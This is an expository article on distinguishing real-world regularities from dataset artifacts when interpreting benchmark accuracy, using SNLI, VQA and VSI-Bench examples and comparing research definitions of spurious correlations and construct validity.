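# Real-World Regularities and Dataset Artifacts: How to Tell Them Apart When Interpreting Benchmark Accuracy

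## Background: how a model can be right without doing the task

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure an ability of an AI model, such as reading or seeing. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly. Accuracy is a misleading measure of the ability when the model had another way to reach the right answers. It may have used ordinary knowledge about the world, which may well be part of the ability, or accidental patterns from how the dataset was built.

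*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), the paper behind a widely used dataset of questions about photographs, gives "What color is the banana?" as an example of a question that a model can answer ("yellow") without looking at the picture. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different case in VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos. Some of these questions involve counting, such as how many chairs are in a room, and the correct answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". A model that always answers "2" would get those right without watching any of the videos.

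The two guesses seem different in kind. Somebody who had never heard of the dataset would also guess "yellow", because bananas are usually yellow. The guess "2" depends on how often that answer appears in this dataset's answer key, and another team filming other rooms could easily have ended up with mostly threes. We call the banana pattern a world regularity and the counting pattern a dataset artifact. Both are cues, meaning features of a question that predict its answer, whether or not a model should use them.

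The contrast is a bit less sharp than that, though. Green bananas exist, and a photo collection may hold fewer of them than a shop does. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) asked workers to pick, from 24 similar photographs, one that would change the answer to a question. Workers often could not find one, and the paper's example is a banana that isn't yellow. Small counts are also probably more common than large ones in most rooms, so the answer "2" partly reflects the world too.

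Accuracy doesn't show whether a model did the task, because it measures only whether answers match the key. If 52 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2", a model that always says "2" scores 52%. A model that counts but often miscounts in cluttered rooms could get the same score.

Agrawal and colleagues had people answer questions without seeing the photograph, and they got 25.8% of the questions with numerical answers right. On the same kind of question, a rule that gives the most common answer for each question type got 35.8% on a related portion of the test data. The best model in the paper, which did see the photograph, got 36.8%. People who can't see the photograph can use what they know about the world, but they don't know which answers are common in the dataset, so a good part of the rule's ten-point lead over them presumably comes from the dataset.

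### Three task formats and a few terms

In natural language inference, each item has a short premise and a short hypothesis, and the model picks one of three labels. The label is entailment if a reasonable reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if they would infer that it must be false, and neutral if they could infer neither. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

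In visual question answering, the model gets an image and a question and produces an answer, usually a word or a short phrase. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes the task as p(a | I, q), the probability of an answer a given the image I and the question q. A model that guesses "yellow" without looking at the image uses p(a | q) instead, and a single correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model used. Because people disagree on open-ended answers, the 2015 dataset has ten human answers per question, and a model's answer earns min(n/3, 1) points, where n is the number of people who gave it.

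In a multiple-choice item, the model must pick the correct answer from a list of options. This format can be combined with the others. For example, the 2015 visual dataset also came in a version with 18 options per question. The options can then contain cues too.

A model learns from examples in the training set, and researchers score it on a separate set of examples, the test set. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, for instance 25% with four options. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task.

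Fine-tuning can teach a model the cue along with the task, or instead of it. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The training questions had the same regularities as the test questions, though none of them had leaked from the test set.

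### How SNLI's hypotheses came to predict their labels

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, made this problem famous in language research. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) built it because existing inference datasets were too small for training neural networks. They recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The dog sentences quoted above are the examples from the workers' instructions.

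The procedure yielded 570,152 pairs. Since every premise got one hypothesis per label, the three labels are almost equally common, and always guessing the same label would be correct about a third of the time. Workers had instructions to use "only the caption and what you know about the world", so SNLI allowed world knowledge. The labels were mostly sound. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and the consensus matched the label the original worker intended 91% of the time.

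The problem came from how workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given caption and label. For an entailment, many workers made the caption more general, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a detail that the caption neither supported nor ruled out, often an adjective or a purpose. One neutral hypothesis for a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks says she is selling them "to help provide for her family". For a contradiction, they negated something or said the person was asleep, which rules out nearly any activity. Cats are also common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

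Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues catalogued these habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) and suspected that the instructions encouraged some of them. In those instructions, the example entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and the example neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

To measure how well these habits alone could predict the label, they then trained fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They were partly inspired by the Story Cloze test, which asks for the right ending to a short story. A classifier had achieved the best results at the time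 on that test by looking at the writing style of the two candidate endings and ignoring the story.

| Dataset | Study | Majority-class baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 35.5% | 55.5% |

MultiNLI is a later dataset built with the same writing procedure on texts from several genres. The figures here are for genres that also appear in its training set.

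Inference is a relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, so a model that reads only the hypothesis is not doing the task. Such a model still got two thirds of SNLI right. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets they tested, by the widest margins where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. On three of the five datasets where people had only labelled existing pairs, it did no better than the baseline.

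These results show that cues were available, but not that a model with access to both texts relied on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues scored the leading models of the time on the items that fastText had missed, and accuracy fell sharply. They concluded that the field had overestimated its success.

In one of the ten datasets, the hypotheses state properties of people and things, for example that somebody was sentient. The hypothesis-only network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and correctly rejected the same claim about a campaign. Anyone who knows what the words mean could do that without the premise. Poliak and colleagues treated this as a separate category of bias, "not strictly wrong" as language understanding, though they still wanted designers to know which items need the premise. The network scored 86.6% on that dataset, against a baseline of 65.4%, but we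 can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from word meanings and how much from quirks of the data.

Language models also leave clues to the label when they write the hypotheses, so hurried crowd workers are probably not the whole explanation. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to three language models from 2023 and had them write hypotheses. Classifiers that saw only those hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, against 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written original. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in the training data that GPT-4 wrote, typically to contradict what the people in the caption were doing. Newer models may write with more variety, but writing to a requested label seems to leave traces whether a person or a model does it.

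### Why "not" is hard to classify

Negation seems to be the clearest artifact on the list. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of the SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" are contradictions, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. But these words don't determine the label. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is not more cheerful than the woman", and a model that predicts contradiction whenever it sees "not" will get this pair wrong.

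But denying a statement is also an ordinary way to contradict it. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, and attributed 17.6% of them to negation. In SNLI, only 3.3% of contradictions contain one of the three negation markers. The two studies counted differently, so the comparison is rough, but it hardly suggests that SNLI's workers overused "not" when writing contradictions. Negation helps predict the contradiction label because it is even rarer under the other labels. It appears in only 1.1% of entailments, for example. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) found negation in 0.8% to 16% of sentences in seven of the eight datasets it covers, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English. So "not" may be informative in a benchmark partly because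 the benchmark lacks the everyday negations that contradict nothing.

"Nobody" is a stronger cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in its data was a contradiction. The paper points to how easy it is to negate a premise, and notes that inference datasets built on captions treat the caption as a complete description of the scene. If the caption mentions a boy in a pool, "Nobody is in a pool" must be false. The link therefore comes partly from what "nobody" means and partly from the workers' habits, but a good deal of it comes from the choice of photo captions, which often describe people doing things.

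The best evidence for how much workers contribute to these patterns comes from an experiment that changed how people wrote hypotheses for the same task. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had professional annotators write hypotheses in empty boxes, as for MultiNLI, and then in boxes pre-filled with the premise for them to edit. With empty boxes, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. With pre-filled boxes, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 57.9% to 40.4%.

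English had not changed between the two conditions, so much of the original link must have come from the procedure. What remained was not necessarily the natural rate, however, because pre-filling the box probably copies the premise's own negations into all three hypotheses. That would weaken the cue for reasons unrelated to how people contradict each other.

### What a wrong reading costs

A designer who mistakes an artifact for ability will overestimate what the model can do. Goyal and colleagues worried that visual models that did not use the image led researchers to overestimate the models' abilities, and that this would hold back work on vision. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, adds that someone might recklessly deploy such a system where mistakes do serious harm.

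That paper is mainly about the opposite error. A designer who treats every cue as cheating will mark down a model for knowing that bananas are yellow or that a dog is an animal, though the second is a real inference. Bowman argues that understating ability makes researchers less credible and leaves everyone less prepared for what more capable systems will do. Someone who operates a system that visibly works has little reason to believe researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.

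## What makes a correlation an artifact

To avoid both errors, a benchmark designer needs some way of deciding which correlations a model may use. Researchers have proposed several. Some define a dataset artifact, and others define a "spurious correlation", a looser term for a correlation that a model should not rely on. The definitions disagree quite a lot, which is easiest to see on a few fixed examples:

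- "Amazing" in a positive review. In sentiment analysis, a model decides whether a review is positive or negative, and reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive.
- "Pizza" in a positive review. If the people who wrote the reviews happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" also predicts a positive label.
- "Cat" in a contradiction. This is the link in SNLI that probably comes from its many photographs of dogs.
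- "Joe Biden" as the answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?", asked in 2022 with no further context.

### Patterns in the data but not in the task

The most natural definition of an artifact is based on where the correlation comes from. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) compare D, the distribution that the training data came from, with D*, an ideal distribution for the task that researchers want a model to learn. A feature, such as the presence of a word, is an artifact if it correlates with the label in D but not in D*.

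This fits the counting questions in VSI-Bench, where the answer "2" was so common partly because of which rooms ended up in the dataset. It also puts the fault in the collection as a whole, since, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out, artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. A hypothesis about a cat can be a valid contradiction of a caption about a dog, and the problem is only that SNLI has too many examples like it.

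Nobody can observe D*. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call it hypothetical and say that sampling from it usually costs too much. As a stand-in, they suggest imagining well-trained annotators who know the subject and label examples drawn carefully from the settings where the model will be used.

A designer could come fairly close to the real distribution of reviews by sampling real ones at random. "Amazing" would still predict a positive label in that sample, so it isn't an artifact. The correlation between "pizza" and a positive label is an artifact if only this dataset's reviewers rate pizza above other dishes, but not if diners in general do. "Joe Biden" isn't an artifact as long as most people who asked the question in 2022 meant the president at the time.

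For natural language inference, it's unclear what one would sample to measure D*. Outside paid dataset projects, people don't write one true, one possible and one false sentence about a caption. We can be fairly confident that "cat" would not signal contradiction in a collection with fewer dog photographs, but this is a judgement about how SNLI was made, not a measurement of D*.

Even with reviews, somebody has to choose D*. Film reviews on IMDb sometimes contain a rating such as "8/10". Pezeshkpour and colleagues count these ratings as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text that doesn't state the answer outright. But real reviewers do write ratings, so a random sample of real reviews would contain the same correlation, and the ratings are an artifact only under that description of the task.

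### Treating every single-word correlation as spurious

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) assumes a form for the missing distribution. It argues that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label. If x_i is the presence of a word and y is the label, then p(y | x_i) should be uniform, with probability 1/2 for each of two labels or 1/3 for each of three. The paper calls a task with this property a competency problem.

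They argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can follow "not", or be sarcastic, and a competent speaker wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The correlation in real reviews reflects how often people use the word in each way, so a model can exploit it without understanding how the sentence fits together. A test of understanding therefore has to remove the correlation. "Amazing", "pizza" and "cat" are all spurious under this definition, and so is "Joe Biden" if we extend the definition from fixed labels to free-form answers.

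Applying the definition takes some judgement, because whether a correlation is a problem depends on the construct, the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful to somebody who just wants reviews sorted correctly. They call it a red herring only when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

They also give a simple model of how the imbalance gets into a dataset. Imagine that half of all possible texts containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. A person collecting examples draws a text at random. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the person throws it away with probability r and draws again. Out of every 100 draws with "amazing", 50 positive texts and 50(1 − r) negative ones survive, so the share of positive texts among the survivors is

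p(positive | "amazing") = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0, half of the surviving texts with "amazing" are positive. With r = 0.5, two thirds are, and with r = 1, all of them are. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people think this way, only that the results resemble those of many known biases. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and only makes it easier to detect.

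To detect it, they use a standard statistical test. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share expected without bias. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Suppose a word occurs in 100 items of a three-label dataset and 60 of them are contradictions. With p₀ = 1/3, the numerator is 0.267 and the denominator 0.047, so z is about 5.7. If the word occurs in only 10 items and 6 are contradictions, the share is the same but z is about 1.8.

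For one word chosen in advance, a z of 1.8 would be borderline evidence of a real imbalance. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and with that many tests some words will look imbalanced by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the cutoff for z to roughly 5. The word with 100 occurrences clears that cutoff, but the word with 10 does not. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label. Without some correction for rare words, it would give both words the same score.

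Under the rejection model with two labels, a cutoff of 5 detects a bias of r = 0.5 after about 225 occurrences of a word, and a bias of r = 0.1 after about 9,000. Large datasets therefore tend to show more artifacts than small ones. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their test on 24% of SNLI's training data, it flagged many fewer words.

On the full dataset, the test picked out "cat", "sleeping" and "nobody", as earlier work had. It also picked out common function words. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

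Models seem to learn even these weaker links. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. On average, it gave the linked label a higher probability for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

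A high z shows that a word's labels are unbalanced, but not whether using the word to predict the label is legitimate. In a large enough sample of real film reviews, "amazing" would get a very high z because of what it means. "Nobody" also gets one in SNLI. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 training items with "nobody" that are contradictions and 13 that are not, which gives a z of about 68. The meaning of the word and the choice of captions both contribute to that figure, and the test can't separate their effects.

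Gardner and colleagues run into this in a second example, about grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" modifies the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies the noun. They treated each verb-preposition pair as one feature and looked for pairs that predict which word the phrase modifies. For "have" with "of", the phrase nearly always modifies the noun, because English hardly allows anything else. In a footnote, they say that such pairs are not artifacts. This is surely right, but they had to know English to make the exception, since the statistics look the same whether a pair reflects a rule of English or an artifact.

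### Whether changing the word changes the answer

Another approach is to ask whether the correct label would change if somebody swapped the word for another and left everything else alone. If the label would never change, it is counterfactually invariant to that word. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) turned this idea into a formal condition on models, whose predictions shouldn't change in such cases either.

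Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to compare invariance with the uniformity that Gardner and colleagues ask for. Every sentence has a food, a linking phrase and a description, as in "The pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the description. A number α controls how strongly food and sentiment go together:

| Kind of sentence | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
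|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 40% |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 40% |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 10% |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 10% |

With α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so "pizza" is informative. But changing "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive, so the label is invariant to the food. Eisenstein considers correlations like this the artifacts worth removing. Another group of diners might well prefer sushi, and a model that had learned to associate pizza with positive sentiment would then do worse. The link between "delicious" and positive sentiment is much less likely to change from one group to another.

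A word can also satisfy uniformity but not invariance. The grammar can express a positive opinion as "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one as "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Suppose the negated form appears exactly half of the time for each opinion. Then half of the sentences with "delicious" are negative and half of those with "wasn't" are positive. Neither word predicts the label, so this dataset passes the test for a competency problem, even though changing "was" to "wasn't" always reverses the sentiment.

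People say "was delicious" far more often than "wasn't disappointing". If a grammar uses the form without negation 90% of the time for both positive and negative opinions, then 90% of sentences with "delicious" are positive, even if no writer is biased. Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to bias and priming in the people who write the data. Full uniformity requires an exact balance at every choice in the grammar, and a larger grammar has more choices, so real language will almost never be fully uniform.

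Among the four examples, the causal view gives the intuitive answers for "amazing", which affects the label, and "pizza", which doesn't. It also gives the intuitive answer for "Joe Biden", since changing "president" to "vice president" in the question changes the answer.

The correlation between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI is one of the standard examples of an artifact, but the causal view gives no grounds for calling it spurious. Given the caption "A dog is running through a field", an SNLI worker would call the hypothesis "A cat is running through a field" a contradiction. Replacing "cat" with "dog" makes it an entailment, so the label is not invariant to the word. Invariance is about whether a word matters within an item, but the problem with "cat" is how often workers chose it when writing contradictions.

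*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to describe how a word relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an item with a different label would change that label to the one in question. Both are zero for "Titanic" in a film review. "Not" in a contradiction is often necessary but rarely sufficient. The paper adds that such a word can affect the label and also be over-represented because of workers' habits, which seems to be what happened with "cat".

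A good model should respond to words like "not", but not to those words alone, so neither uniformity nor invariance is quite the right requirement for them. Joshi and colleagues trained a model only on items whose premise and hypothesis share most of their words, with the three labels balanced. It did badly on items with little overlap, especially entailments. They ran the same kind of experiment with "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, which is irrelevant to inference, and the model performed almost equally well on items with and without it. Balancing seems to make a model ignore a cue when the cue is irrelevant to the task, but not when the label partly depends on it.

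Another weakness of the causal view is that somebody must know the causes. Eisenstein knows them in the toy grammar because Eisenstein wrote it. The paper treats the text as the cause of the label, but notes that even this direction is debatable. SNLI's workers, for instance, started from a label and wrote text to fit it. No one can write a full causal model of English, but people know parts of one, such as that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acted in the film. Eisenstein concludes that no useful definition of spuriousness can do without such knowledge.

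### Balancing everything leaves nothing to learn

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept the premise that context can reverse the meaning of any word, and draw further conclusions from it than Gardner and colleagues did. Their toy training set has four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the word pairs, and it will then probably label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

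If "good" is spurious because context can reverse it, "very good" must be spurious for the same reason, and a designer would have to balance pairs of words too. XOR, a function that outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, shows the problem with this. The left half of the table is a complete training set for XOR. The right half has the items that would balance the pairs, each preceded by an extra symbol "x".

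| Original item | Label | Added item | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | x 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | x 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | x 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | x 1 1 | 1 |

In the original items, neither input predicts the label by itself, but the two together determine it. With the added items, each of the four pairs, such as "0 0", occurs once with each label, so a pair no longer predicts the label. A model could still learn from three symbols at a time, since the "x" marks the added items. But if the designer keeps balancing combinations up to the length of the longest text, every complete text becomes equally likely to have any label, which makes the answer key noise.

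Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations while leaving enough to learn from. Balancing runs into practical problems well before that point. Serrano and colleagues reweighted the training examples of SNLI and two other datasets to make thousands of individual words less predictive of the label, but this made pairs of words more predictive. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased but still did better on items where a word appeared with its usual label.

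### Knowledge that readers fall back on

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset is desirable. They cite an estimate that only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit. Readers fill in the rest with defaults. In 2022, the sensible default answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. If the question was about 2019, the answer was Donald Trump, and if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*, the answer was Josiah Bartlet. Balancing the dataset to remove the link between the question and "Joe Biden" would remove knowledge that competent readers use.

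The same goes for common sense, such as that people like getting presents or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. Defaults sometimes mislead people. Many think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, because a country's largest city is often its capital. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model to ask for clarification or decline to answer when it can, and they don't want models to fall back on social stereotypes at all.

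Defaults also go out of date. The OECD's *Meta’s AI misfires cause misinformation, censorship and forced follows* (2025) records that Meta's chatbot still named Joe Biden as president days after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion on name of US president* (2025) reports that Meta started its emergency procedure for urgent faults. A benchmark that still had "Joe Biden" in its answer key would have marked the chatbot's wrong answer as correct.

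Newer research suggests this is a common weakness. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, asked models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, including the most recently inaugurated US president. Before instruction training, two small models named the instance that was current at the end of their training data in only 4% of cases, and an earlier one in 81%. After instruction training, they declined to answer more than half the time. Larger models probably do better, but an outdated default can persist in a model trained on newer text.

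The fallback argument explains why removing "Joe Biden" would be a mistake, but it doesn't distinguish one default from another. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves say that a default can come from a dataset artifact, as with "cat", or from history and culture, as with Biden, which again defines artifacts by their origin. "Pizza" is a poor candidate for a default even if most people like pizza, because someone reading a review can see the reviewer's opinion and doesn't need to guess it.

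### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. This definition is a poor guide to which correlations a model should ignore. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither affects the other, so the correlation is statistically spurious, but it is stable and a model could use it to predict the tides quite well.

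Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers to find out what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. They found four complaints: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it doesn't hold on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or it does harm. Often several apply at once. Bell and Wang discuss a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to rely on a metal token, which technicians at different hospitals place in slightly different positions. The token has nothing to do with lungs, the pattern will fail at a new hospital, a doctor wouldn't use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

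Data alone can't show that a correlation is an artifact. To call a cue irrelevant, a researcher needs a description of the task. Every correlation fails on some possible data, so a researcher who objects to such a failure has to say which data matter. Comparing a model with people doesn't settle the question either, because people differ in how they see and reason, and developers want models to do better than people at some tasks.

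Showing that a correlation is a real-world regularity doesn't show that a model should use it, because using it may cause harm. For example, online abuse disproportionately targets minorities, so mentions of these groups predict abusive posts. But a moderation model that uses this correlation will penalize innocent posts by or about members of these groups.

### Where the definitions agree

The table applies four of the definitions to the examples. Most of the entries are inferences, because no paper discusses all four.

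| Definition | "Amazing" | "Pizza" | "Cat" | "Joe Biden" in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the ideal task (Pezeshkpour and colleagues) | Acceptable | Depends on diners in general | Artifact | Acceptable |
| Any single-word correlation (Gardner and colleagues) | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Predictive, though changing the word never changes the label (Eisenstein) | Acceptable | Spurious | Acceptable | Acceptable |
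| Not a default that readers need (Schwartz and Stanovsky) | Acceptable | Probably spurious | Artifact | Acceptable |

The authors agree more than the table suggests. None of them defends a model that predicts contradiction whenever "cat" appears, or thinks that "amazing" should determine the label regardless of context. They also broadly agree that balancing can remove some unwanted correlations, and that a large dataset of natural language will always contain others. Eisenstein says outright that we can't tell from the data alone which correlations are bad, as do Bell and Wang, and Gardner and colleagues concede this by making an exception for "have" and "of".

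Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Gardner and colleagues want to know whether a model can work out meaning from a combination of words, so it makes sense for them to remove every single-word shortcut, including those that reflect real-world regularities. Schwartz and Stanovsky care about communication, which depends on knowledge that people leave unstated. A benchmark for the first ability could reasonably exclude a cue that a benchmark for the second has to keep.

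## Deciding what knowledge a test-taker may use

The designer therefore has to start by deciding which ability the benchmark should measure. This means writing down the construct, the population of cases the score should generalize to, and the knowledge that a competent reader (a person who has the ability) may use.

Many benchmark papers are vague about what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were for terms that people define in many different ways, such as harmlessness. For such terms, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what doesn't count, for instance that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning.

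The population matters because test questions are often unusual. AIME is an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME scores wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers. The convenient numbers are a normal feature of the population if the designer only wants to know about competition problems, but they are an artifact of the exam if the designer wants to know about arithmetic in general.

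A rule about permitted knowledge can be short. SNLI's instructions, for example, allowed world knowledge. The former paper version of the SAT, an American college admissions test, was stricter. According to the fact sheet *SAT Suite of Assessment Reading* (2022), its reading questions never tested prior knowledge of a topic. But the passages came from subjects like biology and economics, and students who knew some biology could still use it. If a benchmark requires knowledge that the designer doesn't want to measure, Bean and colleagues recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores.

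Designers should make these decisions before anyone looks at model results, because a designer who knows which models benefit from a cue may be tempted to allow or forbid it to get the ranking they expected. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a benchmark of everyday decisions and fixed the rule for including a scenario before running any model on it. The rule required an average naturalness score of at least 4 out of 5 from human raters, which would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. They lowered the threshold to 3 based only on the human ratings, and logged the change.

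### Construct validity

Researchers in educational testing have worked on this problem much longer than machine learning researchers have. Their goal is construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the trait or ability the test is meant to assess. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, stresses that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. The same questions can therefore support one claim about a model but not another.

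An interpretation of test scores can be wrong because the test leaves out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. It can also be wrong because scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is construct-irrelevant variance. An unrelated factor can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge is worded so densely that poor readers fail it. It can also make a test too easy, as when clues in the format give answers away or some people already know a reading passage well.

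Shortcuts mostly make a benchmark too easy. But a designer who removes every cue risks underrepresentation, meaning that the test leaves out part of the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a common-sense test would measure little common sense if it excluded every question that common sense could answer.

School tests often compare people, so a clue that helped everybody equally would do little harm. But researchers often read benchmark accuracy as an absolute level, such as "the model gets 80% of spatial questions right", and a clue makes that reading misleading even if it helps every model equally.

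Messick admits that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes both knowledge and communication, so a test of mathematical power should measure both.

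Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied the idea to well-known machine-learning benchmarks and argued that no dataset can measure "general" language or visual understanding. A construct that broad also makes it very hard to say which knowledge is off limits. The vocabulary isn't settled. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) classifies dataset artifacts under internal validity, which concerns whether the variable of interest caused the result. It uses the term construct validity for whether the task and its metrics capture the ability.

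### Where a cue comes from and whether a model may use it

Whether a model may use a cue is a separate question from where the cue comes from. Asked "How tall is the refrigerator?", a language model can give a good estimate from what it has read about appliances. That knowledge is true and would be appropriate in a test of common sense. In a test of vision, however, a model that answers this way hasn't shown that it can see anything. Brown and colleagues therefore count any pattern that makes the visual input redundant as a shortcut, "regardless of origin".

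| Origin of the cue | Permitted by the construct | Not permitted by the construct |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Knowing that fields are outdoors, in SNLI | Estimating a dishwasher's size from the usual size of dishwashers, in VSI-Bench |
| The dataset or test format | Ruling out answer options by their last digit, in SenseMath | Answering "2" to every counting question, in VSI-Bench |

A strict ban on knowledge of appliances would be odd even in a test of vision, since people use familiar objects to judge the scale of a room. But dishwashers barely vary in size, so test-takers can answer the dishwasher questions from that knowledge alone. Brown and colleagues suggest dropping such questions or finding more varied examples.

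A designer may want models to use a cue that exists only because of the test format. In the table's example, *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure number sense, so using arithmetic shortcuts is the skill under test. Somebody with number sense computes 98 × 14 as (100 − 2) × 14, or 1,400 − 28 = 1,372, but recognizes that 73 × 14 has no such shortcut and uses another method.

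SenseMath has 4,800 multiple-choice items covering eight kinds of shortcut. Each problem has a version with a strong shortcut, one where the shortcut helps only a little, and a control without one. In one category, the shortcut is to eliminate options by checking their last digit, their rough size, or whether they are even. Zhuang and colleagues count this shortcut because number sense includes checking whether an answer is plausible without working it out, even though multiplication problems outside of tests don't come with a list of possible answers.

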